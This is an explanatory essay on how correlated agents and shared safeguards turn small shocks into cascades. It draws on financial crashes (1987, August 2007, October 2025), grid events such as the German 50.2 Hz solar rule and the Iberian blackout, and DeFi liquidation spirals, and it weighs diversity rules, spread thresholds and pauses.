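| | Chance that a given bank fails | Chance that exactly one fails | Chance that both fail |
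|---|---|---|---|
| Each bank holds a different asset | 10% | 18% | 1% |
| Both banks hold half of each | 4.6% | 0% | 4.6% |

An even split minimizes a bank's risk of failure. But when both banks choose it, whenever one fails, so does the other, and the chance that both fail is more than four times as high.

The better arrangement depends on how much harm a double failure does. If it does twice as much harm as a single failure, the even split is better because it leads to fewer failures overall. If it does more than five times as much, perhaps because no healthy bank remains to take over the customers, separate assets are better. A designer of an agent platform can ask the same question. If ten agents fail one at a time, the others may cover for each one, but none can if all ten fail at once.

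### August 2007

In the second week of August 2007, hedge funds that used computers to pick shares suffered sudden losses. According to press reports, some had lost 5 to 30 per cent since the start of the month. The S&P 500 rose on August 7 and 8, the first two days of heavy losses.

The funds kept their trades secret, so Khandani and Lo simulated a simple strategy of the same type in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (2007). Each day it bought shares that had done worse than average the day before and bet against those that had done better. Competition had cut the strategy's returns since 1998, and by 2006 a fund needed positions worth about eight times its capital to match the return it could once get from positions worth twice its capital. With that much borrowing, the simulated fund lost 4.64 per cent on Tuesday, 11.33 per cent on Wednesday and 11.43 per cent on Thursday,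 then gained 23.67 per cent on Friday.

Khandani and Lo think that one large investor had to sell quickly, possibly to cover losses on mortgages. Its sales lowered the prices of shares that similar funds owned, and its purchases to close short positions raised the prices of shares those funds had bet against. The funds then cut their own positions, which deepened the losses. A fund that closed its positions on Thursday evening had lost about a quarter of its capital and missed the rebound.

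The rebound fits forced selling better than bad news, which would have had a more lasting effect. But the evidence is indirect, and the first seller has not been identified. In a follow-up, Khandani and Lo (2011) found signs in transaction data of two waves of selling, on August 1 and August 6. They also concluded that market makers temporarily withdrew capital starting on August 8.

Funds of this kind typically held several hundred positions, so each was well diversified. But their portfolios overlapped, as the two banks' did. The overlap arose because the funds had searched the same historical data for patterns, and many used risk models from the same few commercial suppliers.

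### Requiring agents to differ

Persaud argued that regulators should encourage diversity and perhaps impose it. Concern about AI is now fairly common among supervisors. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) cites reports by the Bank of England, the International Monetary Fund and others that describe concentration and correlation as threats to financial stability. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, has given a similar warning. A rule against similarity could take several forms, but an agent's owner could comply with any of them on paper without changing much.

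| Requirement | How to measure compliance | How compliance can be only nominal |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on the share of one model or provider | Record the model behind each agent, and give all agents the same test scenarios | Models with different names behave alike |
| Different data or objectives | Alter one data source in a test and count the agents that react | Several vendors resell the same data, or one model gets ten job titles |
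| Higher capital charge for similarity | Compare each owner's trades with everyone else's during past falls | The owner adds small opposite trades that it will drop in a crisis |
| Varied timing | Check when agents make decisions and send orders | Agents have different schedules, but the same price alert wakes them all |
| Duties on suppliers | Audit which base model and version each customer receives | A reseller declares its own brand and not the model underneath |

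**Caps.** Kim and colleagues found two models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, that gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions both got wrong, though they knew of no publicly stated link between the two. A cap based on names would count these models as different, so it is better to group models by how they behave in tests. The tests should include steep price falls, because agents that differ on quiet days may all sell in a crash. A cap on each provider still limits the damage from an outage or a faulty update, but the evidence on shared providers suggests it would do little to diversify agents' judgements.

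A platform can also estimate similarity without knowing anything about the models. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models voted on each software package. The variance in the number of yes votes was 3.1 times what independent voting would produce, so the five models were equivalent to 5 ÷ 3.1, or about 1.6, independent voters. A platform could make the same calculation using the number of agents selling each minute. That number includes agents that rightly react to the same news, which is useful because their sales also move the price.

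Begin and colleagues gave ten copies of a model different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert. The correlation between their errors fell from 0.60 to 0.44, with no measurable loss of accuracy. Making some agents' answers more random lowered the correlation by about as much but reduced accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. Neither result shows that the agents would still act differently in a crisis. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) found that three models from different companies all sold their entire position after one fake headline. The simulated markets covered later, which use mixed models and varied clocks, test these remedies more directly.

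Capital charges suit the conflict that Beale and colleagues describe, because a lower charge can compensate owners for differing from one another. In the two-bank example, a bank that gives up the even split raises its own chance of failure by 5.4 percentage points. If failure would cost its owners $100 million, the reduction in its charge must be worth at least $5.4 million a year to them. The supervisor should base the charge on past falls and change it slowly, because a charge that jumped during a crash would force similar owners to sell, as a value-at-risk limit does.

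**Timing.** Random delays would spread out the agents' sales without reducing the total, as they do with demand from Britain's car chargers. The agents that sell last are likely to get the worst prices, so their owners have a reason to ignore the delays. The platform would have to enforce them by holding orders back.

A model provider could send each update to another five per cent of its customers each day, so that a fault reaches only a few agents before somebody notices. Begin and colleagues suggest that platforms monitor the effective number of agents and consider requiring disclosure of each model's origin. Daníelsson and colleagues would be careful about who receives such information. A supervisor that knows traders' total position can act early, but publishing it gives every trader the same information and may make them act more alike.

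### The case against diversity rules

Owners have good reason to object if a rule forces them to use a worse model. In *TimeSeek* (2026), a study of ten forecasting models, the model whose errors were least correlated with the market's did poorly on the most uncertain questions. Since the best models tend to resemble one another, requiring owners to use different models would probably make some agents less accurate.

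In a group, less correlated errors can offset some of that loss. Ten agents with an error correlation of 0.40 give as accurate an average as ten with a correlation of 0.68, even if each agent's typical error is 24 per cent larger. But this helps only someone who uses the average. An owner who relies on one agent is fully exposed to its errors, which is another reason to compensate owners. A less capable model may not make the market worse. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), the smallest model tested produced the most efficient market, although that was a simple experimental auction.

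Different systems may also have learned from much the same data and may read the same news, and diversity rules can't remove the correlation this causes. If the correlation between different models stays at 0.40, the effective number can never exceed 2.5, however many models a platform admits. A platform therefore still needs caps and halts for when all its agents act alike.

Some strategies that make a market more varied can destabilise it. The 40 accounts in the position-limit example each added 0.03 to the gain, for a total of 1.2. If 20 of them switched to a different model that sold twice as much after each fall, the agents would be more varied, but the gain would rise to 1.8. If instead ten of the original 40 switched to buying 300 contracts for every one per cent fall, the gain would drop to 0.6. A supervisor should therefore test how all the agents together respond to a falling price,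 and give credit for differences only if they reduce that response.

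## Keeping individual safeguards from setting off a cascade

Agents that otherwise differ may still have the same safeguard. A stop-loss order, for example, protects an investor by selling automatically once the price falls to a set level. One investor's sale hardly affects anyone else, but if thousands of investors use stop-loss orders, their sales lower the price, which triggers more of these orders. Any safeguard can cause this problem if it responds to a signal that others share, such as a price or the voltage on a power line, and its response changes that signal.

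### A ladder of stop-loss orders

Suppose investors have placed stop-loss orders for 2,000 shares at $100 and another 2,000 at each whole dollar below that. Bad news lowers the price to $100. Selling 100 shares lowers the price by 4 cents in a deep market and 6 cents in a thin one.

| Batch | Price after the sale, deep market | Price after the sale, thin market |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $99.20 | $98.80 |
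| $99 | No sale | $97.60 |
| $98 | No sale | $96.40 |
| $97 | No sale | $95.20 |

In the deep market the price stops 20 cents above the next trigger. In the thin one each batch pushes the price past the next trigger, and the cascade continues until the orders run out or new buyers arrive. The difference comes down to one product:

gain = shares triggered per dollar of fall × dollars of fall per share sold

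The gain is 2,000 × 0.0004, or 0.8, in the deep market and 2,000 × 0.0006, or 1.2, in the thin one. A gain below one still makes a fall worse. If the investors spaced their orders evenly, with 20 shares at every cent, a $1 fall in the deep market would trigger sales that lowered the price by another 80 cents, then 64 cents, and so on. The total fall is the first fall divided by (1 − gain), or $5 here.

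### Stop-loss orders in currency markets

Osler (2001) found that real stop-loss orders in currency markets cluster strongly at round numbers, so the gain can be above one at those prices even if it is well below one on average.

A follow-up, *Stop-Loss Orders and Price Cascades in Currency Markets* (2002), opens with the dollar's fall against the yen in October 1998, which Daníelsson and colleagues also used as an example, and its fall of over 3 per cent on March 7, 2002. A market commentary quoted in a later version, *Stop-Loss Orders and Price Cascades*, describes one wave of stop-loss selling as the dollar broke through 130.50 yen and another at 130. After the dollar fell below 129.80, it dropped to 129.40 within seconds.

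To test whether this was a pattern, Osler used minute-by-minute prices of the dollar against the mark, the yen and the pound from January 1996 to April 1998. The 2002 paper reports that exchange rates trended unusually rapidly at the levels where stop-loss orders tend to cluster. The price data don't show which orders traded, so the evidence depends on where stop-loss orders usually sit.

The pound's crash on October 7, 2016 shows both halves of the product increasing. The pound fell about 9 per cent against the dollar in early Asian trading and soon recovered much of the loss. According to the Bank for International Settlements' *Report on sterling "flash event" released by the Markets Committee* (2017), the market was vulnerable to one-sided selling at that hour, traders were selling pounds to hedge options, and stop-loss orders added to the sales. *New data sheds light on sterling flash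 crash*, from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, found that investment banks and other dealers made the fall worse by withdrawing from the market. The stop-loss orders increased the number of pounds sold for each cent of fall, and the dealers' withdrawal increased the fall for each pound sold.

### How portfolio insurance worked

Portfolio insurance, which many American pension funds used in 1987, resembled a stop-loss order split into many small steps. A computer model calculated how to split a fund between shares and cash at each level of the market. The fund sold shares as prices fell and bought them as prices rose, hoping to share in the gains while limiting its losses.

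In a simplified version, a fund with $100 million wants to keep at least $90 million. It holds shares worth five times its cushion above that floor, or $50 million. If shares fall 10 per cent, the fund loses $5 million and its cushion halves, so its target for shares drops to $25 million. It still has $45 million in shares, so it must sell $20 million. The plan protects the floor unless prices drop more than 20 per cent before the fund can trade.

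In stories.finance's *Investigating the 1987 Stock Market Crash*, a former staff member of the presidential commission recalls that funds were protecting $60 billion to $90 billion of shares in this way. If they had applied the simplified rule to $60 billion of shares, a 10 per cent fall would have required them to sell $12 billion.

The Brady report (Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms, 1988) found that portfolio insurance had also helped push prices up before the crash, because pension funds bought more shares in the belief that they could sell quickly if the market fell.

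### The crash of October 1987

The decline began on Wednesday, October 14, when the American trade deficit came out about $1.5 billion higher than expected and members of Congress announced a bill to end tax benefits for financing takeovers. The Dow fell 95 points that day.

Part of the fall came through the futures market. Portfolio insurers usually sold index futures because these were quicker and cheaper to trade than shares, and several had no authority to sell their clients' shares. When their selling made futures unusually cheap, traders called index arbitrageurs bought the futures and sold the matching shares. In one hour around midday, these trades made up almost a quarter of the volume on the New York Stock Exchange.

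According to the task force, the news set off "mechanical, price-insensitive selling" by portfolio insurers and by a few mutual funds that had to pay departing investors. Hedge funds, investment banks and some other institutions then sold because they expected more such selling. Their sales lowered prices further, which required the insurers to sell more.

On Monday, October 19, three portfolio insurers sold just under $2 billion of shares, and three sold futures equivalent to another $2.8 billion. A few mutual funds sold about $900 million. After midday, arbitrageurs could no longer use the exchange's automated order system effectively, and share and futures prices diverged. By noon on Tuesday the Dow stood just above 1,700, while futures implied a level near 1,400. Between the previous Tuesday's close and Monday's close, the Dow fell 31 per cent and American shares lost about $1 trillion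 in value.

The task force blamed an "illusion of liquidity". Each insurer had planned to sell into a market that could easily absorb its orders alone, but together the insurers needed far more buyers than the market had.

### Why hidden selling matters

The insurers sold $4.8 billion of shares that Monday, which was a lot for a few firms but only about 0.13 per cent of the market. The task force's figures imply that American shares had been worth about $3.75 trillion before the crash. It is hard to see why selling so little should cut the market's value by a fifth.

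*Market Liquidity, Hedging, and Crashes* (Gennotte and Leland, 1990) models a market in which investors use prices as information about what shares are worth. This makes the market much less liquid than in older models, so a crash can occur even with relatively little hedging. Brunnermeier and Pedersen cite the model as an example of how a market becomes fragile when traders don't all know how much portfolio insurers will trade.

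Suppose buyers will take 1,000 extra shares for every dollar that the price falls below their own valuation. If they know that a sale of 1,000 shares comes from a portfolio insurer, they keep their valuation and the price falls by $1. If they don't know, they may suspect that the seller has bad news and lower their valuation. If they lower it by 80 cents for every dollar the price falls, each dollar drop makes the shares look only 20 cents cheaper, so the price has to fall $5 before they will buy all 1,000 shares.

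If insurers sell 300 shares for each dollar the price falls, the same amount of insurance produces a gain of 0.3 when buyers recognise the selling and 1.5 when they don't.

### How much of 1987 insurance explains

Staff at the CFTC (1988), which regulated the futures market, rejected the idea that portfolio insurance and index arbitrage had caused the crash. They argued that the cascade theory relied on assumptions that might not match how people traded, and that it described at most a brief realignment of share and futures prices resulting from a change in the market's overall level. *Preliminary Observations on the October 1987 Crash* (1988), from Congress's audit office, the GAO, attributed the crash to a mixture of economic, political, psychological and trading factors. Share prices also fell steeply in countries where portfolio insurance was rare, which is hard to reconcile with explanations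 that mainly blame it.

More recent work weakens the objection that the sales were too small to explain the crash. Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023) measure time in market events instead of seconds, and conclude that seemingly small imbalances between buyers and sellers can explain very large crashes.

The two sides are easier to reconcile if insurance amplified a fall that something else began. With a gain of 0.5, news that would have lowered prices by 11.3 per cent on its own would have produced Monday's 22.6 per cent fall. With a gain of 0.8, an initial fall of 4.5 per cent would have been enough. Insurance probably made the crash worse, but how much worse is uncertain because the trading records show only how much the insurers sold, not how far prices would have fallen without them.

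### German solar power and the 50.2 hertz problem

On a power grid, frequency rises when generators produce more than customers use and falls when they produce less. European grids aim for 50 hertz. German requirements from 2005 and 2006 obliged generators on local networks to switch off immediately at 50.2 hertz. The rule made sense for a single generator, since reducing output corrects a surplus. Döring, of the consultancy Ecofys, notes that solar power played a negligible part at the time.

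By 2011, solar plants supplying about 9 gigawatts could switch off at the same moment on a sunny day, according to an Ecofys study cited in *Grid-related ancillary services*, by the German economics ministry (BMWi). Europe's shared reserve could replace only 3 gigawatts. A small surplus of power could therefore have turned into a large shortage, because the solar plants switching off would have moved the frequency in the right direction but much too far. If the frequency then fell to 49.5 hertz, wind farms and other plants with 27 gigawatts of capacity would have switched off too, pushing it even lower.

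Germany's *Systemstabilitätsverordnung* (Bundesministerium der Justiz, 2012) ordered a refit of inverters, the devices that connect solar panels to the grid. Where possible, an inverter had to reduce its output gradually as the grid frequency rose. If it couldn't, it received its own switch-off point between 50.25 and 51 hertz, and grid operators had to spread these points evenly across the affected capacity. After switching off, an inverter had to wait at least 30 seconds before reconnecting, to prevent repeated switching.

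The planning study, FNN's *Study on the 50.2Hz problem* (2011), estimated that about 4 gigawatts of solar capacity would change to gradual reduction, leaving 5 gigawatts to be divided among separate switch-off points. The ordinance allowed 16 such points for plants on low-voltage networks. If that capacity were spread evenly, about 310 megawatts would switch off at each point, roughly a tenth of the reserve.

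FNN estimated that refitting about 315,000 systems would cost €65 million to €175 million. Installers had to visit most of them, and the smallest rooftop systems were exempt. pv magazine (2014) reported that the work was delayed because network operators, owners, installers and manufacturers all had to take part. Choosing different settings at the factory would have been far cheaper. Gradual reduction has been mandatory for new inverters across Europe since 2018, and Clean Energy Wire reports that it has already helped steady the frequency on some occasions.

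### Data centres that disconnect together

On July 10, 2024, a failed lightning arrester on an American power line led data centres drawing about 1,500 megawatts to disconnect from the grid. NERC, the grid's reliability body, describes the event in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. Equipment on the line tried three times from each end to restore the connection, which brought the total to six faults in 82 seconds. Each fault lasted 42 to 66 milliseconds and cut the local voltage to between 25 and 40 per cent of normal.

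Many of the data centres had a counter that switched them to backup power after three voltage dips within a minute. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 megawatts of demand dropped off the grid at once. The data centres stayed off the grid for hours because staff had to reconnect them by hand. The line's automatic retries and the data centres' counters were both ordinary protections, but the retries turned one dip into three, which was enough to trigger the counters.

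This did no serious harm. Losing so many customers raised the grid's frequency and voltage, but operators brought the voltage back to normal. In a larger event on July 22, 2026, a fault in Northern Virginia caused data centres using 2,970 megawatts to disconnect, according to PJM, the operator of the regional grid. The loss of their demand raised the voltage, and this time the high voltage caused another 1,099 megawatts to disconnect. PJM put the overall drop at about 3,800 megawatts.

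Dividing the second wave by the first gives a gain of about 0.37, which fits a cascade that died out. This is a rough estimate for one morning, when operators were also acting to lower the voltage. More data centres with the same settings would raise the gain.

Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said the data centres were disconnecting too early. The federal energy regulator has told NERC to submit a first set of enforceable standards for such customers by the end of 2026. Requirements to stay connected through short disturbances, known as ride-through requirements, should follow in 2027.

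### The Iberian blackout

On April 28, 2025, a cascade of failures cut power to more than 50 million people in Spain and Portugal, for up to 16 hours in parts of Spain, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, which summarises the final investigation report. A panel of 49 European experts found many interacting causes, none of which would have brought down the grid alone.

The shared signal was voltage. Alternating current carries reactive power, which does no useful work but affects voltage. Generators that absorb reactive power help hold the voltage down. When high-voltage protection disconnects one of them, that generator stops absorbing reactive power, and the voltage can rise for every generator still connected.

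ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing from the association of European grid operators, gives the main losses:

| Time | Generation lost | Place |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW | Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW | Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW | Five provinces |

By 12:33:21 the ordinary power lines to France and Morocco had disconnected. Including reductions at other plants, Spain had lost more than 2.5 gigawatts of generation in about 78 seconds.

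Spanish rules left a thin safety margin, letting the main 400-kilovolt grid reach 435 kilovolts at times while requiring generators to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age. Some disconnected before the voltage reached those limits. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) describes protections that acted without delay or measured voltage away from the plant's grid connection point. At least ten disconnections broke the applicable requirements, according to Digital Substation.

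Earlier damping measures had made the grid more vulnerable. In the half hour before the blackout, operators calmed two episodes of oscillation by cutting exports and reconnecting lines. This left the lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage. During the oscillations, operators had also switched off some of the equipment that absorbs reactive power. They had to reconnect it by hand and ran out of time.

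The automatic defence plans worked as designed but did not stop the cascade. They cut off customers when generation runs short, which protects the frequency but does not lower a high voltage. In the panel's simulations, larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. The evidence has gaps, however. The panel could not explain some of the disconnections, and pv magazine reports that several plant owners told investigators they had no fault records.

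### Designing safeguards that don't add up to a cascade

In the thin market with the ladder of stop-loss orders, spreading the same orders over twice the price range would halve the gain from 1.2 to 0.6. The operator should spread thresholds according to the size of each agent's response, as Germany did, because a few large agents at one trigger can outweigh thousands of small ones. Agents with the earliest triggers will act most often, so the operator may need to rotate the settings or compensate those agents' owners. Spreading reduces the chance that a small fall becomes a large one, but a large enough fall will still reach every trigger.

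**Pausing instead of selling** when the price falls keeps an agent from adding to the triggered sales. An investor can get part of this benefit by setting a minimum price on a stop-loss order, but risks keeping the shares through a deeper fall. Pausing is a poor safeguard for market makers because when they leave, every remaining sale moves the price further. Language-model trading agents and forced sales of crypto collateral, both covered later, involve the same choice.

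**Announcing automatic sales in advance**, with their size and reason, makes buyers less likely to mistake them for bad news. The notice has to reach everyone, early enough for buyers to raise money. In 1987, some institutions guessed that portfolio insurers would have to sell and sold first, while other investors could see only falling prices. Even a public notice lets fast traders sell ahead of the announced order, so announcing sales works best when there are enough buyers who can wait. An owner who can't expect enough of these buyers should reduce the automatic selling itself.

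**Equipment should stay connected through short faults.** A ride-through rule should state how far, for how long and how often the signal may move, and where the equipment must measure it. The longest fault in the 2024 data-centre event lasted 66 milliseconds, so a requirement to tolerate one dip of 100 milliseconds would have covered each fault individually. But the counters would still have disconnected the data centres at the third dip, so the rule must cover repeated faults too. The limits must stay within what the equipment can survive and leave some margin between the normal operating range and the point of disconnection.

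Reconnection also needs a rule, because agents that all reconnect at once can cause a second disturbance. NERC advises grid operators to agree in advance on how quickly large customers may reconnect. The Iberian panel also recommended investigating every unexpected disconnection during normal operation, when a wrong setting interrupts one plant's output rather than a country's power supply.

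## Halting cascades in decentralised finance, where no one is in charge

Decentralised finance often has no equivalent of a power grid's operators, who can step in when automatic protections fail. Its loans and trades run on smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that anyone can use and that may have no single owner able to stop them. Protection against a cascade has to be built into these programs before trouble starts, unless somebody holds a key that can interrupt them.

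### How a liquidation works

Borrowers can use a lending contract without identifying themselves, so the contract requires collateral, usually worth 1.2 to 1.5 times the loan. For example, someone who owns ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, can deposit it and borrow a stablecoin, a token meant to stay worth one dollar.

If the loan grows too large relative to the collateral, anyone may repay part of it and take collateral at a discount. Programs called liquidation bots compete to do this. The contract can't look up market prices itself, so it uses a price oracle, a service that feeds outside prices to contracts.

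The economist Zhiguo He gives an example in comments published with *Systemic fragility in decentralized markets* (Lehar and Parlour, 2022). A borrower deposits ether worth $100 and borrows $75, the most the contract allows. The ether's value falls to $90. A bot repays $50 of the loan, receives ether at a 10 per cent discount, sells it for $55.56 and keeps the difference. The remaining $25 loan is backed by $34.44 of ether, which brings it back within the limit.

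A bot needs little money of its own, because it can take out a flash loan, which it repays within the same transaction. If any step fails, the blockchain cancels the whole transaction. But to repay the loan, the bot normally has to sell the collateral at once, which lowers its price.

### A spiral with three loans

Many tokens trade in pools that set prices by formula. In the common design, the quantities of the two assets in the pool, multiplied together, must stay constant. Ignoring fees, a sale of ether changes its price as follows:

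new price = old price ÷ (1 + ether sold ÷ ether in the pool)²

Suppose a pool holds 100,000 ether and $10 million, so ether costs $100. Three borrowers have each deposited 3,000 ether, and bots may liquidate a loan once it reaches 75 per cent of its collateral's value. The oracle copies the pool's price. Bots repay each loan in full, take ether at a 10 per cent discount and sell it in the pool.

| Loan | Ether price that triggers liquidation | Ether sold | Price afterwards |
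|---|---|---|---|
| $225,000 | $100 | 2,500 | $95.18 |
| $218,250 | $97 | 2,548 | $90.62 |
| $211,500 | $94 | 2,593 | $86.31 |

The first sale sets off the second, which sets off the third, as with the ladder of stop-loss orders. If bots could repay only half of a loan at a time, the first sale would be 1,250 ether and the price would stop at $97.55, just above the next trigger. The remaining half of the first loan would also be safe again. A pool twice as deep would also keep the price above that trigger.

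The example leaves out arbitrage traders, who buy ether when a pool sells it too cheaply and so push the price back up.

### What the liquidation records show

Lehar and Parlour examined 42,324 liquidations between 2018 and 2022 on Aave and Compound, two of the largest lending platforms. The median liquidation was only about $3,600. When a liquidation happened alone, the bot's sale did not measurably affect the overall price movement, which is consistent with arbitrage traders quickly reversing any impact it had.

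Waves of liquidations did more damage. In waves of at least 100 liquidations, bots sold an average of 10.93 per cent of the pools' reserves and moved the price by 18.73 per cent, which matches the pool formula exactly. Across the sales that Lehar and Parlour could trace, 38.7 per cent of the price movement remained five blocks (a little over a minute) later. On the worst day, May 19, 2021, bots liquidated 2,007 loans with $504 million of collateral, and ether fell 41 per cent. For comparison, *Measuring DeFi Risk* (2026) estimates that in the six months to May 2022 a fall of about 30 per cent would have put borrowers in trouble.

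He objects that bad news for all of crypto would lower prices and cause liquidations at the same time, so prices and liquidations can move together without a feedback loop. The finding about single liquidations is evidence against this but doesn't settle it, since bad news is also more likely to produce a wave of liquidations. He suggests November 26, 2020 as a cleaner test. Dai, a stablecoin, rose to about $1.30 on Coinbase, the exchange Compound used as its price source. People who had borrowed Dai seemed to owe 30 per cent more, and bots liquidated $130 million of loans although the collateral had not lost value.

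Bots may also start some of the waves. In about two-thirds of 43 large waves, liquidators had moved the collateral token out of their wallets shortly beforehand. They may have been selling it to push loans over the threshold, although a transfer doesn't prove a sale. Anyone can read each loan's trigger price on a blockchain, so traders don't have to guess at forced sales as they had to in 1987.

### The mechanisms and who can start them

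| Mechanism | What starts it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on how much of a loan bots may liquidate at once | Always in force | A badly covered loan takes several rounds to clear |
| Delayed or averaged price | Always in force | Liquidation comes too late in a real crash |
| Auction with a minimum length | Each liquidation | Too few bidders may turn up |
| Withdrawal limit | The contract, when outflows cross a threshold | Lenders hurry to leave first |
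| Pause key | A small group of key holders | They may be slow, mistaken or self-interested |
| Automatic closing of winning positions | The exchange's software, when losers can't pay | Traders lose positions they may need as hedges |

**Liquidation caps** work best when a loan is only just over the limit. In He's example, ether had already dropped to $90. Capping the liquidation at half the loan would leave $37.50 of debt against $48.33 of ether, a ratio of 78 per cent, so a second liquidation could follow immediately. If the debt exceeds 90 per cent of the collateral's value, each sale at a 10 per cent discount leaves the remaining loan worse covered.

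**Averaged prices** protect borrowers from brief or manipulated price moves. Aave and Compound both use them, according to *Liquidation Dynamics in DeFi and the Role of Transaction Fees* (2026). With a ten-minute average, the first sale in the spiral would take about six minutes to trigger the second, giving arbitrage traders time to restore the price.

But if ether were falling by $10 a minute, the market price would already be about $75.50 when the average reached the second trigger of $97. If the contract took its 10 per cent discount off the average, it would offer ether at $87.30, more than the market price, and no bot would buy. The delay would end the cascade only by preventing liquidation, and the lenders would bear any further fall.

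**Withdrawal limits** are mainly a defence against theft. ERC-7265, a proposed standard for Ethereum contracts, would halt or delay withdrawals when outflows exceed a threshold. With a limit of 25 per cent a day, a thief exploiting a flaw in a contract that holds $100 million could take at most $25 million on the first day. Meir Bank, one of the proposal's backers, argues in The Block's *Ethereum community members propose new standard to mitigate DeFi hacks* that teams usually react too late to stop a theft by hand.

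According to the news site ForkLog, the backers expect few false alarms because daily outflows reach 25 to 40 per cent only in a hack. A panic could also cross that threshold, and lenders who see the limit approaching have a reason to withdraw before it is reached, a form of the magnet effect. The designer must also decide whether collateral going to liquidation bots counts towards the limit. If it does, the limit could block liquidations in a crash.

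Upside's *Circuit Breaker, Pausing, and Liquidity Stress* describes a gentler mechanism, a token bucket that limits how fast lenders can withdraw without locking them in. It allows more money out after recent deposits.

### MakerDAO, March 2020

MakerDAO issues Dai to borrowers who deposit collateral. In 2020 it auctioned the collateral of failed loans to bots called keepers, which paid in Dai. On March 12 and 13, crypto prices fell by more than half within 36 hours. So many people tried to trade that Ethereum's fees soared and transactions were delayed or failed.

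MakerDAO's *The Market Collapse of March 12-13, 2020* (2020) reports that about 1,200 loans went into liquidation, producing 4,447 auctions for roughly four keepers. One keeper had technical problems, another ran out of Dai, and the other two began bidding almost nothing. Such bids won 1,462 auctions of up to 50 ether each because no one bid against them, according to ForkLog. Losses came to $8.325 million.

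A borrower with a $100 loan and $150 of ether should have got back $37 after the debt and a 13 per cent penalty were deducted. Glassnode's *What Really Happened To MakerDAO?* explains that borrowers whose ether was sold for nothing got nothing back. MakerDAO was short by about 5.4 million Dai. Its rules made holders of MKR, the token used to vote on how the system runs, responsible for the shortfall, so the contracts created and sold 20,980 new MKR, which diluted existing holdings. The holders later declined to compensate borrowers.

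MakerDAO had cut the auctions' minimum length from three days to ten minutes, according to CoinDesk's *For DeFi's Sake, Maker Should Take Blame for Black Thursday Losses*. Ten minutes is long enough when bids arrive in seconds, but not when they are stuck in a queue. MakerDAO changed the auction settings after the crash and later redesigned the auctions. A reserve price would protect against this more directly, because a contract that rejects bids below 80 per cent of the oracle price can't give ether away. But the contract may be left holding unsold ether while the price keeps falling.

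Accounts differ on whether late oracle prices helped. MakerDAO thought the delay helped by giving borrowers more time to add collateral and keepers more time to find Dai. The Block's *MakerDAO won't compensate Vaults affected by liquidations during the March market crash* (2020) attributed the failed auctions to the delay, because ether had dropped to about $88 while loans due for liquidation at around $100 were still waiting. The extra time can have helped only those who could get a transaction through, and MakerDAO itself reported that borrowers struggled to do so.

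Liquidation still depends heavily on a few bots. *A Multi-Venue Solana/DeFi Microstructure Data Corpus* (2026) covers 18,750 Aave liquidations from 2023, 2024 and 2026, and the top five liquidators carried out 46 per cent of them. However, more bots can stand in for them than in 2020. *Signals and Spoils* (2026) reports 53 liquidators on Base, one of four networks it studied, during the crash of October 10, 2025.

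### The crash of October 2025

That crash began after President Trump threatened a 100 per cent tariff on Chinese imports. Exchanges forcibly closed more than $19 billion of traders' positions in about a day, according to FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* (2025). About $16 billion of these were bets on rising prices, and the steepest falls happened within 25 minutes, according to CoinDesk figures republished by Cryptonewz (2025).

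Bitcoin fell more than 14 per cent from its high that Friday. CoinShares' *Billions in liquidations* describes how a smaller token, ATOM, briefly fell from $4 to $0.001 on Binance, the largest crypto exchange. The stablecoin USDe dropped to $0.65 there and set off further liquidations.

Crypto markets had no automatic trading halts like those on stock exchanges. Most of this trading took place on exchanges run by companies such as Binance, which were technically able to install them. These exchanges instead relied on forced closure, insurance funds and, when those were not enough, auto-deleveraging (ADL), which automatically closes winning positions.

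Chitra (2025), in *Autodeleveraging*, gives an example of why an exchange might need autodeleveraging. A trader deposits $1,000 and bets $10,000 that a price will rise. The exchange plans to close the position after a 9 per cent fall, but the price drops 12 per cent before it can. The trader has lost $1,200, which is $200 more than the deposit. If the insurance fund is empty, the exchange closes the position of someone who bet the other way and uses part of that person's profit to cover the $200.

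Auto-deleveraging (ADL) can stop a cascade because the exchange closes the losing position against a winning one instead of selling into a falling market. But the winning trader may own the asset and be using the position to protect against a fall in its price. Closing the position removes that protection, so the trader may sell the asset, which would restart the selling elsewhere.

On Hyperliquid, auto-deleveraging closed $2.1 billion of positions in 12 minutes, affecting 19,337 wallets. Chitra estimates that losing traders were about $100 million short and that the exchange took $45 million to $51.7 million more from the winners than it needed. Like most exchanges, Hyperliquid ranks winners by profit and leverage and closes the highest-ranked positions first. If two traders have each made $300 and the shortfall is $200, the exchange can take the full $200 from one of them under this rule,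 while a proportional rule would take $100 from each. Chitra proves that under mild conditions only the proportional rule meets three tests of fairness, including that splitting a position between accounts must not change the loss.

The estimate of the excess depends on reconstructing what would have happened without ADL, and Chitra revised it after public criticism. The paper also suggests that Binance overused ADL by more than Hyperliquid did, but Binance's account-level data aren't public. By late November 2025 Hyperliquid had regained little of its lost business, while some rivals were back to their earlier levels. Critics blamed Hyperliquid's ADL policy, although traders may have had other reasons to leave.

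### The case for and against a pause

Pauses are meant for events like the false Dai price at Compound. The bots followed their rules correctly, but those rules gave them no way to detect that the price was wrong. Without a pause, liquidations triggered by such an error continue until no eligible loans are left. A person might have noticed the error, but a pause that needs several key holders to sign can take 15 minutes to an hour, longer than Hyperliquid's whole ADL episode.

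A pause can also leave lenders with losses when prices fall. Suppose key holders stop liquidations in the spiral example, and ether drops to $70 on other exchanges, which the pause doesn't cover. The second borrower owes $72.75 for each ether deposited, so the lenders are short by $2.75 per ether. If the pause also blocks deposits, borrowers who want to add collateral can't, and bots may liquidate them as soon as the pause ends.

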